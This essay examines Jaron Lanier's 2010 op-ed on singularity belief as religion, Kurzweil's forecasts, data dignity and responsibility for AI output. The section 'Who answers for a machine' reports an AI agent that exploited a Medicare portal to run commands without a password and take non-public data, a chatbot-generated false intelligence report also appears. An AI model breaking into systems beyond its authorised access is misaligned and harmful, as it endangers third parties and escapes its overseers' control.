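# Jaron Lanier's "The First Church of Robotics" and the claim that belief in the singularity is a religion

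## What Lanier wrote in 2010 and what he was answering

"The First Church of Robotics" is an opinion essay by the American computer scientist Jaron Lanier, published in the New York Times on 9 August 2010. Lanier objected to describing software as intelligent. He wrote that news stories about clever machines encourage people to treat computers as fellow creatures rather than as tools. He thought this lowered our idea of what a person is and let people dodge responsibility. He thought engineers talk this way because they fear death like everyone else, and some of them have built a faith around a coming superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. His closing sentence was "We serve people best when we keep our religious ideas out of our work." The science blog MindBlog reprinted it among long extracts from the essay in *The first church of robotics*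 (2010).

Lanier was an insider who had founded VPL, an early virtual-reality company, and given virtual reality its name. By 2010 he was a scholar-in-residence at Berkeley and was also working with Microsoft's research arm. When the Los Angeles Times profiled him that January in *Jaron Lanier*, he would say only that he was trying to help Microsoft "make stuff". Two days after the op-ed, Reynolds (2010), in *The futures that don't need us, that didn't happen*, observed that the criticism was not new, since Lanier had published a similar manifesto about a decade earlier and a book that year. The op-ed, however, reached a larger audience, and it ran shortly before the Singularity Summit, a conference that weekend for people who took the singularity seriously.

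### The singularity, and the story Lanier told about it

The singularity is a predicted time when machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. The word goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, who remarked in the 1950s that accelerating technology seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. He was apparently thinking of ordinary technical progress. The statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in 1965. He described a machine that surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Good thought such a machine more likely than not before 2000.

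In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge linked the word "singularity" to a mechanism, the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. He told a NASA symposium that he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four ways it might come: computers that are "awake", large networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and computers, or biological improvement of the human mind.

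The best-known version of the singularity in 2010 came from Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who worked on text and speech recognition. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, defined it as a future period in which technical change is so fast and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. He called anyone who understands this, and has thought about what it means for their own life, a "singularitarian". (Others use the word for someone who expects a singularity and thinks people should act to make it go well.) He based his reasoning on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that evolution, first biological and then technological, speeds up because each stage supplies the tools for the next. He estimated that the rate of progress doubles every decade. On that estimate, the whole twentieth century amounts to about twenty years of progress at the speed of the year 2000,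 and the twenty-first will amount to roughly 20,000 years.

Kurzweil attached dates. He expected researchers to have reverse-engineered the human brain by 2029, as MIT Libraries (2011) summarised the book, and the singularity to follow in 2045. By 2029, too, a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and cannot tell which is which. AI Impacts, in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), reconstructed the arithmetic behind the later date:

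- All living human brains together perform about 10²⁶ computations per second.
- In the early 2030s a thousand dollars will buy 10¹⁷ computations per second, and the world will spend about 10¹² dollars a year on computing. A single year's new hardware will then come to 10²⁶, as much as the whole species.
- By the mid-2040s a thousand dollars will buy 10²⁶, so a year's new hardware will exceed all human brains a billion times over.

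Kurzweil reserved the word "singularity" for the last of these stages because he thought the early 2030s would not yet expand intelligence profoundly enough. AI Impacts found this puzzling, and it is, because nothing in the calculation explains why the world should stay recognisable when machines match the human race but not when they exceed it a billionfold. Hardware was only half of his case, since he also relied on brain research to supply the software in time. In his later book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he still predicts that AI will pass human level by the end of the 2020s and that the singularity will arrive by 2045.

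Lanier singled out Singularity University, which Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded in 2008 at a NASA research site in California. It ran short courses for graduates and executives on technologies that its founders believed were improving exponentially, but it was not an accredited university. It later changed from a nonprofit into a company. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci treats its existence as a sign of how respectable it had become to believe that computers will soon be transcendently intelligent and that people will "upload" their minds, that is, copy them into machines in the hope of living on.

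Lanier wrote that the university "preaches" a story in which the Internet one day coalesces into a superintelligent AI, comes alive "in the blink of an eye" and takes over the world before anyone notices. He added that some believers expect the new mind to kill us, while others expect it to digitise us so that we can live for ever. *Jaron Lanier on the Religion of Singularity* (2010), a post on the blog The Frailest Thing, quoted the passage about the AI's takeover the same day.

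Kurzweil's book describes a different course of events, in which people merge with their technology over several decades until human and machine can no longer be told apart. Kurzweil insists that the resulting civilisation is still a human one. He also cautions that exponential growth happens at a finite rate, and that it would look like a break in history mainly to people who had not enhanced themselves. In his scheme it is the universe that wakes up, in a sixth and final "epoch" when intelligence spreads outward from Earth and reorganises matter to compute with.

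Lanier's story is much closer to Vinge's, who wrote of networks waking up, used the same phrase about the blink of an eye, and thought the event might surprise even the researchers who set it off. The waking network was only one of Vinge's four routes to the singularity. Lanier knew that the versions differed, because he had said so in print seven months earlier. The passage is therefore a poor guide to what the university's co-founder believed, though it describes something that technologists had seriously proposed. Lanier was more accurate about death. Kurzweil wrote that "our mortality will be in our own hands" and that people would live as long as they wanted, and the charge of religion depends far more on that promise than on the waking Internet.

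### The manifesto of 2000

Both halves of the op-ed have a first draft in an essay that the website Edge published in November 2000. There Lanier (2000), in *One Half a Manifesto*, gave the name "cybernetic totalism" to the belief that everything, people included, is best understood as patterns of information. "Cybernetic" came from Norbert Wiener, who had compared steering a ship with the feedback in a thermostat. Lanier admired the comparison. His complaint was about people who treated it as the only one worth having, and he likened the difference to that between humble science and dogmatic religion. He listed five component beliefs:

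1. Cybernetic patterns of information are the ultimate and best way to understand reality.
2. People are no more than such patterns.
3. Subjective experience does not exist, or is a side effect of no importance.
4. What Darwin described in biology, or something like it, is also the best description of all creativity and culture.
5. Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the computing power that a given sum buys, will improve the quality of information systems as well as their quantity.

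The sixth belief rests on these five. Lanier called it an eschatology, a doctrine of the end of the world. It holds that biology and physics will merge with computer science, computers will overwhelm people, and, "maybe in about the year 2020", being human will become either impossible or very different from anything we know. If, as the earlier beliefs hold, people are only patterns of information, a machine can in principle be everything a person is. If Darwin explains creativity, software can evolve its own intelligence and nobody has to understand how to write it. Moore's Law then means this will happen soon.

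Lanier had philosophical quarrels with the first five beliefs, but his main objection to the sixth was practical, and he asked readers to judge it separately. He said the prophets had confused ideal computers with real ones. Hardware was improving exponentially, but software was not. He argued that large programs were brittle, that they accumulated old code nobody could safely remove, and that the problems they had to solve grew along with the machines. Ten years earlier, his laptop had taken an hour to index its files; his new, much faster one took all night. Without good software to start the runaway, faster chips would only produce what he called "a planet of helpdesks". Lanier acknowledged that this argument assumed the past half-century of programming was a fair guide to the next. Even if that assumption proved wrong, he could still be right that people are more than patterns of information.

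The manifesto also contains the two claims he later made in the New York Times. He described artificial intelligence as "a belief system instead of a technology" and argued that treating machines as autonomous means giving up human responsibility for what they do.

### *You Are Not a Gadget*

Lanier (2010), in *You Are Not a Gadget*, published on 12 January that year, extended the dispute from theory to everyday software. The book's central idea is that programs contain assumptions about people, and that people reduce themselves to fit those assumptions. One example is a Microsoft Word feature that guessed when a user wanted to start an outline. It often guessed wrong, and users then had to work around it. Lanier thought the feature's real function was to promote the idea that computers were coming to understand people better than people understand themselves.

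Another example is MIDI, a scheme for representing the notes of a keyboard synthesiser. A colleague of Lanier's designed it casually, and it became the standard for music software because it was available and easy to build on. Lanier feared that people were also becoming "overly defined" and limited to what a computer can represent. He said Facebook gave its members "multiple-choice identities" by having them describe themselves in ready-made fields.

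He was equally hostile to the "hive mind", the idea that a crowd online forms a single intelligence worth more than the people in it. In 2006 he had attacked Wikipedia on this ground as "digital Maoism". In the book he attacked Kevin Kelly and Chris Anderson. Kelly, a technology writer, looked forward to one global book assembled from everyone's fragments, with no need for authors. Anderson, the editor of Wired, proposed that science could stop looking for theories that scientists understand.

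Ben Ehrenreich, who reviewed the book for the Los Angeles Times, agreed that technology shapes us and could have been designed differently, but he doubted that the damage was as great as Lanier claimed. Most writers he knew used Facebook, and few had reduced their output to status updates. He also thought Lanier blamed programmers for changes that owed at least as much to money. In *The Wonders of Man in the Age of Simulations*, the political theorist Roger Berkowitz reviewed Lanier's book together with Kurzweil's and traced their disagreement to different ideas of what it is to be human. For Kurzweil, he wrote, to be human is to know and to master, while for Lanier people have a mysterious consciousness that no machine can mimic.

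In the book, Lanier also compares the singularity with the Rapture, the belief among American evangelicals that God will carry the virtuous up to heaven just before hell breaks out on Earth. He had grown up in rural New Mexico, where gas stations displayed paintings of cars crashing because their drivers had vanished. In the excerpt that Zócalo Public Square printed as *Jaron Lanier on Staying Human*, he says that singularity books are as common in computer science departments as Rapture pictures are in evangelical bookshops. His comparison is mostly about how such beliefs affect conduct. Someone who expects the Rapture next year has little reason to fix this world's problems, and an engineer who expects the singularity soon may likewise stop designing technology to serve people and start preparing for the singularity instead. Lanier rather hoped for transcendence over thousands or millions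 of years, but he called it fanaticism to get the timing wrong.

He added that neither event "can ever be verified by the living", since the singularity would either upload people as their bodies died or annihilate them in an instant. That is true of the version he describes but not of Kurzweil's, in which people would still be alive in 2045 to see whether anything had happened. He first speaks of a "new religion" when he discusses uploading. In the longer extract that Powell's printed as *An Apocalypse of Self-Abdication*, he argues that anyone who hopes to become immortal inside a computer has to believe that information is real and alive, and will want art, law and the economy rearranged to support that belief.

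### The op-ed in outline

Lanier begins by claiming that the stream of news about smart machines is misleading. His examples include I.B.M.'s quiz-playing computer and robots that teach children. He says he is bothered most by the worry that people who learn to think of computers as people also learn to think of people as computers. The Hannah Arendt Center, in *Jaron Lanier* (2010), picked out his illustration, the New York University professor Clay Shirky, who saw real thought in the forwarding of tweets but credited it to a global brain. After a passage on Google's book scanning, Lanier turns to responsibility and writes that the idea of artificial intelligence gives us "the cover to avoid accountability". He applies this to the recommendations of Netflix and Pandora, and remarks that Silicon Valley would never let such an algorithm, rather than Steve Jobs, choose the design of a new phone.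 Up to this point the essay is about how we see people, and its reasoning does not involve religion.

Lanier asks why engineers so often present their results in a "Frankensteinian light" if thinking of computers as tools gives a clearer view. His answer is the fear of death, which he connects to Singularity University, the idea of the Internet waking up and the hope of living for ever as an algorithm. Ideas about consciousness and souls all rest on faith, he says, and so "what we are seeing is a new religion, expressed through an engineering culture". He warns that religious believers already distrust science and will distrust it more if technologists tell them to wait politely while their souls become obsolete. He ends by describing technology as a service that gives people more room to be kind but leaves the choice with them.

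A reader can accept either argument and reject the other. Someone could agree that "search engine" was the more honest name for I.B.M.'s machine and still expect a singularity in 2045, or regard Singularity University as a church and still think that some programs deserve to be called intelligent. The two arguments have been easy to confuse from the start. On 10 August Kurzweil's own website carried a digest of the op-ed, Kurzweil Library's *The First Church of Robotics* (2010), which places the sentence about a new religion directly before the one about avoiding accountability, although they were not adjacent in Lanier's text.

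## The argument that calling software intelligent lowers people

Lanier's case against the word "intelligence" has four steps:

1. Engineers can describe their results, and go on producing them, without the idea of artificial intelligence.
2. People who use the idea anyway come to see machines as persons, and then persons as machines.
3. The idea also gives people cover to avoid responsibility, because they can pretend that a machine has taken it on.
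4. People should therefore treat computers as "inert, passive tools", take responsibility for every task a machine performs, and double check every conclusion it offers.

If the idea does no work and has these costs, engineers lose nothing by dropping it.

### Whether engineers need the idea

Lanier offered his own career as evidence. He had worked on software that detects facial expressions, which other people would call AI. He called it research on a specific software problem, and refusing to call it AI had not held him back. By contrast, he argued, someone who refused to believe in general relativity could not build a GPS navigation system. A fair test of whether a concept belongs in a science is whether people who reject it can still do the work.

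I.B.M. was then preparing a machine to play the television quiz "Jeopardy". Lanier said the company could have announced a new phrase-based search engine instead, won just as much recognition, and taught the public more about how to use it. He called robot teachers "high-tech puppetry" and thought the children were essentially teaching themselves. That goes a little far, because a child cannot invent the vocabulary of a foreign language, but a person, not the robot, wrote the lesson. Lanier wrote that the tiny devices surgeons use in endoscopy were far more advanced than these robots but drew less attention because nobody presented them as AI.

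Kurzweil had already answered an earlier version of this argument. The manifesto of 2000 had called the whole enterprise of AI an intellectual mistake. Kurzweil (2001), in *One Half of an Argument*, replied that sceptics could always say so, because people stop calling a thing AI once it works. "AI is inherently the set of problems we have not yet solved," he wrote. His examples of forgotten successes included software that reads electrocardiograms, guides cruise missiles and routes email. On this account, every achievement in the field gets renamed, as when I.B.M.'s machine is called a search engine. The observation also helps Lanier, because if "AI" always refers to what machines cannot yet do, the public learns very little from the label about the machines they have.

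"Search engine" was a reasonable name for a program that looked for answers in text people had written, but it fits the systems of 2026 badly. On 8 September that year OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down and produce infinite speeds. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents, programs that carry out many-step tasks on their own, found the proof in 88 hours. They had no published proof to retrieve, and although they can be described as searching among possible proofs, the same description fits mathematicians.

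Engineers also need some notion of goals to predict what an agent will do. A person who knows that an agent is trying to obtain certain data can expect it to try a second source when the first one fails. An accurate list of its arithmetic operations would not help anyone predict this. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting behaviour the "intentional stance", and people routinely take it towards chess programs without regarding them as fellow creatures. So a modest idea of machine intelligence now passes Lanier's own GPS test, although engineers still have no use for the idea that the machine is a person.

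### From machines as persons to persons as machines

Lanier argues that the label does harm because people are social and adapt to whatever behaves socially towards them. He made the point more sharply in a 2023 interview with Florence Read of the website UnHerd, saying that if the judge in a Turing test cannot tell a program from a person, the program may have improved, but "it's also possible that the judge became stupid". He thought there was no logical way to tell which had happened.

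Lanier is right where a person's impression is the only measure. If someone finds a companion chatbot as satisfying as a friend, the program may be remarkable, or the person may have come to expect less of friends. But some tests don't rely on impressions. No one lowered a standard to accept the Navier–Stokes proof, because a computer can check a proof by fixed rules and will reject a bad one however much it impresses readers.

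The Hannah Arendt Center said that applying the word "intelligence" to a technical achievement dumbs down what we mean by it. Kurzweil's observation suggests the reverse, because if people withdraw the word each time a machine succeeds, their standard for intelligence is going up.

The second half of the claim, that people then come to see one another as computers, rests mostly on Clay Shirky's remarks about retweeting. Shirky was talking about people on Twitter. His "global brain" does treat them as components, which Lanier called a "devaluation of human thought", but it is hard to see what the label "artificial intelligence" had to do with it. The influence may run the other way. In Lanier's account of cybernetic totalism, the belief that people are patterns of information comes first, and the belief that machines can equal them follows from it. Lanier's two anecdotes don't show which order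 is right. That would require evidence about how people's views of one another change after they start treating software as intelligent, which he did not offer.

### Scanning books for an AI to read

His other example has aged much better. The historian George Dyson had reported that a Google engineer said of the company's book scanning, "We are scanning them to be read by an A.I." Lanier feared that software built on this view would treat books as "grist for the mill", and that their authors would disappear into one big database.

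This is close to a literal description of how companies train a language model. Software cuts the text into short pieces and has the model guess each piece from the ones before it. After each guess, it adjusts the model's billions of numbers to make the right piece more likely next time. The combined effect of all the books on those numbers is most of what remains at the end. Lanier was wrong, though, to expect the feeling of individual voices to vanish too. A model will imitate a well-known writer on request, usually without any credit or payment to that writer.

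American courts have since had to decide what authors are owed. The thriller writer Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued the AI company Anthropic in 2024. In 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training chatbots on copyrighted books was legal, but that Anthropic had wrongfully taken millions of books from pirate websites. He also allowed the company to scan printed books it had bought and cut from their bindings. In explaining why training was lawful, he compared the models to a reader who hopes to become a writer. Lanier had warned against this comparison, which had a practical consequence in this case because it implies that a model's maker owes an author no more than a reader does.

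Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, and a second judge approved the settlement on 20 July 2026. It pays about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, according to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026), and authors or publishers had claimed about 91 per cent of them. The Anthropic Copyright Settlement website listed the first payments, about 70 per cent of each award, for the week of 23 November. The settlement treats books as separate works with identifiable owners, as Lanier wanted. But it compensates the owners for the way Anthropic obtained the books, so the payment doesn't depend on how much a book influenced the chatbot's answers.

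### "There Is No A.I." and data dignity

Lanier restated his position for the age of chatbots in "There Is No A.I.", an essay that the New Yorker published on 20 April 2023. A few weeks later, he told Read that he regards large models as "giant mash-ups of human creations" and thinks it wiser to see them as a form of social collaboration than as alien minds. He called the collaborative view "equally valid, but actionable", which is a weaker claim than the essay's title. He argued that people who believe they face a supernatural entity have no idea how to regulate it, whereas people who see a collaboration can ask who contributed and on what terms.

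Lanier repeated the case in May 2026 on StarTalk, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson's podcast. Pangambam (2026) transcribed the conversation in *There Is No AI Really (It's Just People)*. Boran (2026), in *There is no AI, just a vast human collaboration*, summarised Lanier's central comparison, which is that a language model resembles Wikipedia, a vast document that many people wrote, except that the model's contributors are less visible and mostly did not volunteer. Lanier had attacked Wikipedia in 2006 for dissolving individuals into a crowd. His newer view of AI is closer to Shirky's global brain, though Lanier wants the individuals identified.

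Lanier proposes that people be credited and paid when their data makes an AI system's output possible, an idea he calls "data dignity". In a talk at Berkeley, which UCTV's *Data Dignity and the Inversion of AI* (2023) summarises, he proposed a "provenance calculation" that would explain each output by the relative influence of particular inputs. He thinks this would also help with safety, because when a chatbot starts behaving strangely, the calculation could show that it was imitating a soap opera or a piece of fan fiction.

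Tracing is easy when a system looks up documents while it answers, because the software can keep a list. It is much harder for what a model absorbed in training. The natural definition of a work's influence is the difference its absence would have made:

influence of work *i* on output *y* = log P(*y*, trained on everything) − log P(*y*, trained on everything except *i*)

Here P is the probability that the model produces that output. To measure the difference exactly for each of the 482,000 books in the Anthropic settlement, a company would have to train the model another 482,000 times. Researchers can estimate it without retraining, but then people's pay depends on how accurate the estimate is.

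Even the exact figure can be unfair. Suppose two books contain the same fact. Removing either one changes nothing, so each scores zero, although the model had to learn the fact from one of them. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, deals with this by averaging a work's contribution over every possible combination of the other works. Thirty books already have more than a billion combinations.

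Many contributions are also tiny. Billions of people have helped models learn ordinary grammar, and NAB Amplify, a broadcasting trade publication, reported that data dignity might not account for such "ambient" contributors. If Anthropic's $1.5 billion went to a billion people, each would get $1.50. Some of what a model can do doesn't come from any particular human text, because developers also train models by setting them problems and rewarding successful attempts. People wrote the problems and the scoring rules, but the model may succeed with a method nobody had written down.

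These obstacles count against "it's just people" as a complete account of how models work, but they count less against paying the most important contributors, which is mainly what Lanier asks for. He also told Read that there is "no fundamental representation inside these things" and no actual meaning, which is hard to reconcile with a system that proves new theorems. He could drop that claim without weakening the case for data dignity, because contributors would still be owed something even if a model understood everything it learned from them.

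### Who answers for a machine

The op-ed's examples of avoided responsibility range from film recommendations, which Lanier thought relatively harmless, to software that judges a student's progress or a homeowner's credit risk. A bank that refuses a loan because of a score can act as though nobody had refused it. This danger is real, but Lanier weakened his own explanation of it when he added that the same holds for "things that we don't even think of as artificial intelligence". If people hide behind software whatever they call it, the name cannot be the main cause. The same problem applies to the case he chose in 2023, the Boeing 737 Max. Nobody had mistaken the plane's flight-correction software for a mind, and he blamed two fatal crashes on how the company sold and documented that software and trained pilots to use it.

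An incident in June 2026 tests Lanier's recommendation. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, running without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one government institute. It then turned to a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It retrieved non-public data, read parts of the server's internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records.

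OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September it emailed an Australian government address meant for tips from the public, where nobody noticed the message until the following afternoon.

On the view that AI is a tool, OpenAI should answer for the attack because it built the agent, set its task and connected it to the internet. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, similarly argued that Australia should prosecute the company, and said that it could have prevented the attack by disconnecting the computer. But the lawyer Blaine Hattie pointed out in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) that an agent has no legal personality and so cannot intend anything. A prosecutor would have to prove the company's intention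 or knowledge, which is very difficult when the agent did something that nobody there had directed or foreseen.

"Passive" is the wrong word for such a machine. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have chosen the portal as a target or decided to break in. Cory Alpert, who studies AI and democracy at the University of Melbourne, described the danger in the Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent* as a hostile act "committed with nobody having made the decision". Lanier himself has granted, in a talk on Edge, that every program is autonomous to some degree. The mistake also matters in practice, because people need to watch a passive tool only while they are using it. OpenAI took almost eight weeks to discover what its agent had done.

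There are other options besides the two the op-ed offers, which are to treat machines as tools or as fellow creatures. In many countries, the keeper of a dangerous dog can be liable for a bite they neither ordered nor expected, and nobody infers from this that the dog is a person or that it is inert. A similar rule for AI agents would keep a person or company accountable, which is what Lanier most wanted, without requiring a false description of the machine.

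Pope Leo XIV reached a similar conclusion about responsibility from a different starting point. On 30 October 2026 he told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility (*Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*, Catholic World News, October 2026). Lanier had asked engineers to keep religion out of their work, so the pope's agreement suggests that Lanier's argument about responsibility does not depend on his argument about religion. The pope's warning is also narrower, since a government can refuse personhood to software and still call it intelligent. The Medicare case shows that refusing personhood is not enough, because Australian law already refuses it and it is still unclear whether anyone can be convicted.

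### Double checking every conclusion

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof gives an idea of how much work Lanier's last demand would require. The proof used ten thousand agents running for 88 hours, or at most 880,000 agent-hours. A person who spent an hour reviewing each agent-hour would need 440 years at 2,000 working hours a year. The review would be shorter if some agents ran for only part of the time or if the reviewer could skip the dead ends, and longer if agents write faster than people can read.

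Nobody has to attempt this, because a computer has checked the proof. A proof checker works on mathematics written in a formal language, in which every definition is explicit and every step must follow from the axioms or earlier steps by a fixed rule. It checks each step and rejects the proof if any step fails. The dead ends no longer matter, nor does who or what wrote the proof. A reader has to trust only the checker, which is far smaller than the output of 10,000 agents.

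People still have to read the theorem's formal statement, because if its definitions don't mean what mathematicians intend, a checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. They also have to decide whether the theorem is the one they wanted. OpenAI's result allows a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. In November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that needs no such force, as Terence Tao reported in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (November 2026). A checker can certify both theorems, but people have to judge which is more interesting.

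Credit for the proof is also disputed. Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up its method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work, and says that the prompts Buckmaster typed into its coding tool in the preceding two months could not have influenced its model. They disagree about the proof's human sources even though the case involves only a few people and a single proof.

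The op-ed's examples are harder to check than a theorem because neither a good borrower nor a student's progress has a formal definition. Lanier compared double checking to looking both ways before crossing on a green light, which takes a second. A loan officer who verifies every credit score from scratch repeats the whole assessment, so the software saves no work. Lanier asked for both double checking and responsibility, but a bank can take responsibility for every loan while rechecking only a sample, provided that it hears appeals and pays for its mistakes.

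Sometimes a full check is worth the time it takes. In September 2026, according to Alpert's account for the Lowy Institute, American forces prepared to intercept a ship in the Middle East because an intelligence assessment indicated that China was using it to move parts of a nuclear weapon. Officials investigated and found that a chatbot had generated the false story. They had time to check, but Alpert fears that leaders may have only minutes in a faster crisis.

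## The argument that belief in the singularity is a religion

Lanier's explanation of why engineers talk as though they were creating life has five steps:

1. Engineers are as frightened of death as anyone else and want an answer to it.
2. The singularity offers one, because a superintelligence could upload people, who would then live on as software.
3. Nobody can count on a "soul-detecting sensor" to confirm that an upload is conscious and is still the same person.
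4. Beliefs about consciousness therefore rest on faith, and all of them do so "equally".
5. A faith that engineers share, and that promises to overcome death, is a religion, which they should keep out of their work.

He also predicted that spreading this faith would worsen the tension between religion and modernity.

### Who hopes to be uploaded

Some people do come to believe in the singularity because they fear death. Foresight Institute's *Jaron Lanier vs. Machine Intelligence* reprints an earlier passage by Lanier about the roboticist Hans Moravec, who openly hoped that people could escape death by moving their brains into machines. Lanier observed that this works only for someone who already believes that machines can be conscious. The programmer Malcolm Pollack admitted in *New Emperor, Still No Clothes*, published the same day as Lanier's op-ed, that technologists like him, "godless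 heathens almost to a man", still yearn for transcendence. An interviewee raised as a Christian told Nautilus, in *Consciousness, Creativity, and Godlike AI*, that Kurzweil's vision was "incredibly appealing" to a 25-year-old who had just stopped expecting to live for ever in heaven.

Lanier, however, was talking about an engineering culture. Geraci surveyed robotics hobbyists and found that 30 per cent had read at least one book by Moravec, Kurzweil or a similar author. At Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, many people told him they had never discussed such claims. In 2008 IEEE Spectrum, a magazine with more than 385,000 professional readers, ran a special report on the singularity, and most of its contributors thought a machine equal to the brain was centuries away at the earliest. Geraci believed that the faith was more common among AI researchers, but part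 of his evidence was Lanier's own remark about singularity books in computer science departments.

### What the sensor would have to detect

Suppose a hospital scans a dying woman's brain and runs the scan on a computer, and the program talks as she did and remembers her wedding. A consciousness detector might show that the program has experiences, but it couldn't show that the program is her. If the scan had left her alive, the detector would react to both of them, and she would still be dying. Anyone who hopes to survive by uploading has to believe both that the copy will be conscious and that it will be them.

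The forecast of superintelligence doesn't depend on either belief. Good's intelligence explosion requires a machine that can design a better machine, and people can test the design without knowing whether the machine that produced it felt anything. Someone could expect machines to overtake us by 2045 and still think that uploading would kill the person uploaded. The missing sensor is therefore a problem for the promise of immortality, but for very little else in the singularity.

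### Computers outside the circle

If every belief about consciousness rests equally on faith, so does Lanier's belief that computers are not conscious. He had admitted as much in his 2000 manifesto, which describes a "circle of empathy", an imaginary boundary that each of us draws around the beings we treat as persons. Lanier wrote that where to draw it is "ultimately a matter of faith". He chose to leave computers outside and gave practical, aesthetic and political reasons, but said the decision rested in the end on "my particular faith".

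This is honest, and it makes his advice to engineers hard to follow. An engineer who keeps every religious idea out of her work can't assume either that a program is conscious or that it isn't. Lanier plainly wants her to treat it as a tool, partly because he thinks people do harm when they treat software as a person. But that reason would be just as good if nobody had ever hoped to be uploaded.

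The word "equally" is also doubtful. No instrument can measure whether another person or a chatbot feels pain, but hardly anyone calls it a religion to believe that one's sister does. She has a nervous system like one's own, pulls her hand off a hot stove, and says that it hurts. A chatbot can produce the same words, but it learned them from people who had been hurt, and it has no nervous system or hand. The belief about the sister therefore has far better support, and Lanier could have used that difference to defend his circle without calling his position faith.

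### Kurzweil's reply of 2001

Kurzweil's reply to the manifesto came nine years before the op-ed, but it is still the fullest from the other side. He conceded a great deal about consciousness. He wrote that no device could detect subjective experience unless its design already contained philosophical assumptions. Scientists can match brain activity with people's reports, but they never observe the experience itself. He concluded that philosophy, "which we sometimes call religion", has a critical role here.

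Kurzweil liked the phrase "circle of empathy", but asked whether Lanier would put neurons inside it. Computers could already imitate a neuron, or even a substantial cluster, in great detail. If replacing one neuron with a replica makes no difference to a mind, replacing the next shouldn't either, and Lanier would have to say at what point the mind disappears. Kurzweil thought Lanier had no answer and had assumed his conclusion, as he believed John Searle had done. Searle, a philosopher, argued that running a program can never by itself amount to understanding.

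The question about neurons shows only that Lanier can't name the point at which a mind would stop. There could still be such a point, or the mind could fade gradually, as a man who loses his hairs one at a time goes bald even though no single lost hair makes him bald. By Kurzweil's own account, no device could check halfway through whether the patient's experience was fading, so he is assuming his conclusion too.

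Kurzweil based the forecast itself on measurements. Lanier had asked whether he chose data points to fit the curves he wanted, and Kurzweil replied that the trend became clearer as he added more machines. Each kind of hardware improves slowly, then quickly, then levels off, and engineers move to another kind when they reach its limits. Computing had already moved from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits.

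Kurzweil answered Lanier's complaint about software by arguing that programmers' productivity was also growing exponentially, though it doubled only about every six years, while the computing power a given sum could buy doubled about every year. He expected to find the software of intelligence by studying the brain region by region. Lloyd Watts had already modelled more than a dozen regions involved in hearing, and Kurzweil thought detailed models of the brain's several hundred regions would exist within thirty years. He also thought programmers would not have to write a mind line by line. He calculated that the human genome contains only 23 million bytes of useful information, less than Microsoft Word, so the brain must acquire most of its complexity by organising itself.

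Lanier gave his best answer to the curves thirteen years later. In *The Myth Of AI*, Lanier (2014) called it absurd to conclude that we will arrive soon because we are accelerating, when we don't know how far away the goal is. On Kurzweil's figures, this objection matters less for hardware than it seems to. If computing power doubles every year and matching the brain turns out to take a thousand times more of it than he thought, the machine arrives ten years late, because ten doublings are roughly a thousandfold increase. For software that doubles every six years, the same mistake means a delay of sixty years. The hardware forecast is an estimate that can be wrong, and "faith" is a poor word for that. The word suits belief in uploading better, because no curve measures whether an uploaded person is still the same person.

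Kurzweil also denied that he was promising paradise. He called the coming changes "neither utopian nor dystopian", because the technologies that might end poverty would bring dangers of their own, and he said that no particular story of the century was inevitable. Almost immediately afterwards, he described evolution as "a spiritual direction". He explained that evolution leads to greater intelligence, creativity, beauty and love, all of which people have described God as having to an infinite degree, and that it is moving rapidly towards that ideal but never reaches it. Geraci adds that Kurzweil's books describe the work as a "spiritual quest" and refer to the need for a new religion. To that extent, Lanier was repeating what Kurzweil had said about himself. However, Kurzweil's graphs of trends such as the price of a transistor don't depend on these spiritual views.

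### The debate with Yudkowsky

In late 2008 Lanier argued the matter with Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small organisation that hoped to make a future superintelligence safe. Their video conversation on the website Bloggingheads lasted about 85 minutes. *A Thoughtful Discussion Regarding The Specter Of Artificial Intelligence* (2008), a blog post from 2 November, lists topics including whether people are machines, whether there is anything but quarks, and Clippy, the cartoon paperclip that offered Microsoft Office users unsolicited help. Yudkowsky held that the brain is a physical system like any other, so people could in principle build a machine that thinks. Lanier held that AI research had an ideology that led to bad software, and that Clippy was its pure expression.

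Yudkowsky and Lanier were asking different questions. Yudkowsky wanted to know whether a belief was true, while Lanier wanted to know what it did to the people who held it. Yudkowsky took "religious" to mean mistaken, and asked which of his beliefs was false. Lanier never named one; he was objecting to how confidently people reason about a subject with so many unknowns. But if engineers should give up a belief because it leads to bad software, they should presumably keep a religious belief that leads to good software, in which case the trouble with Clippy has nothing to do with religion.

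### Reactions in 2010 and 2011

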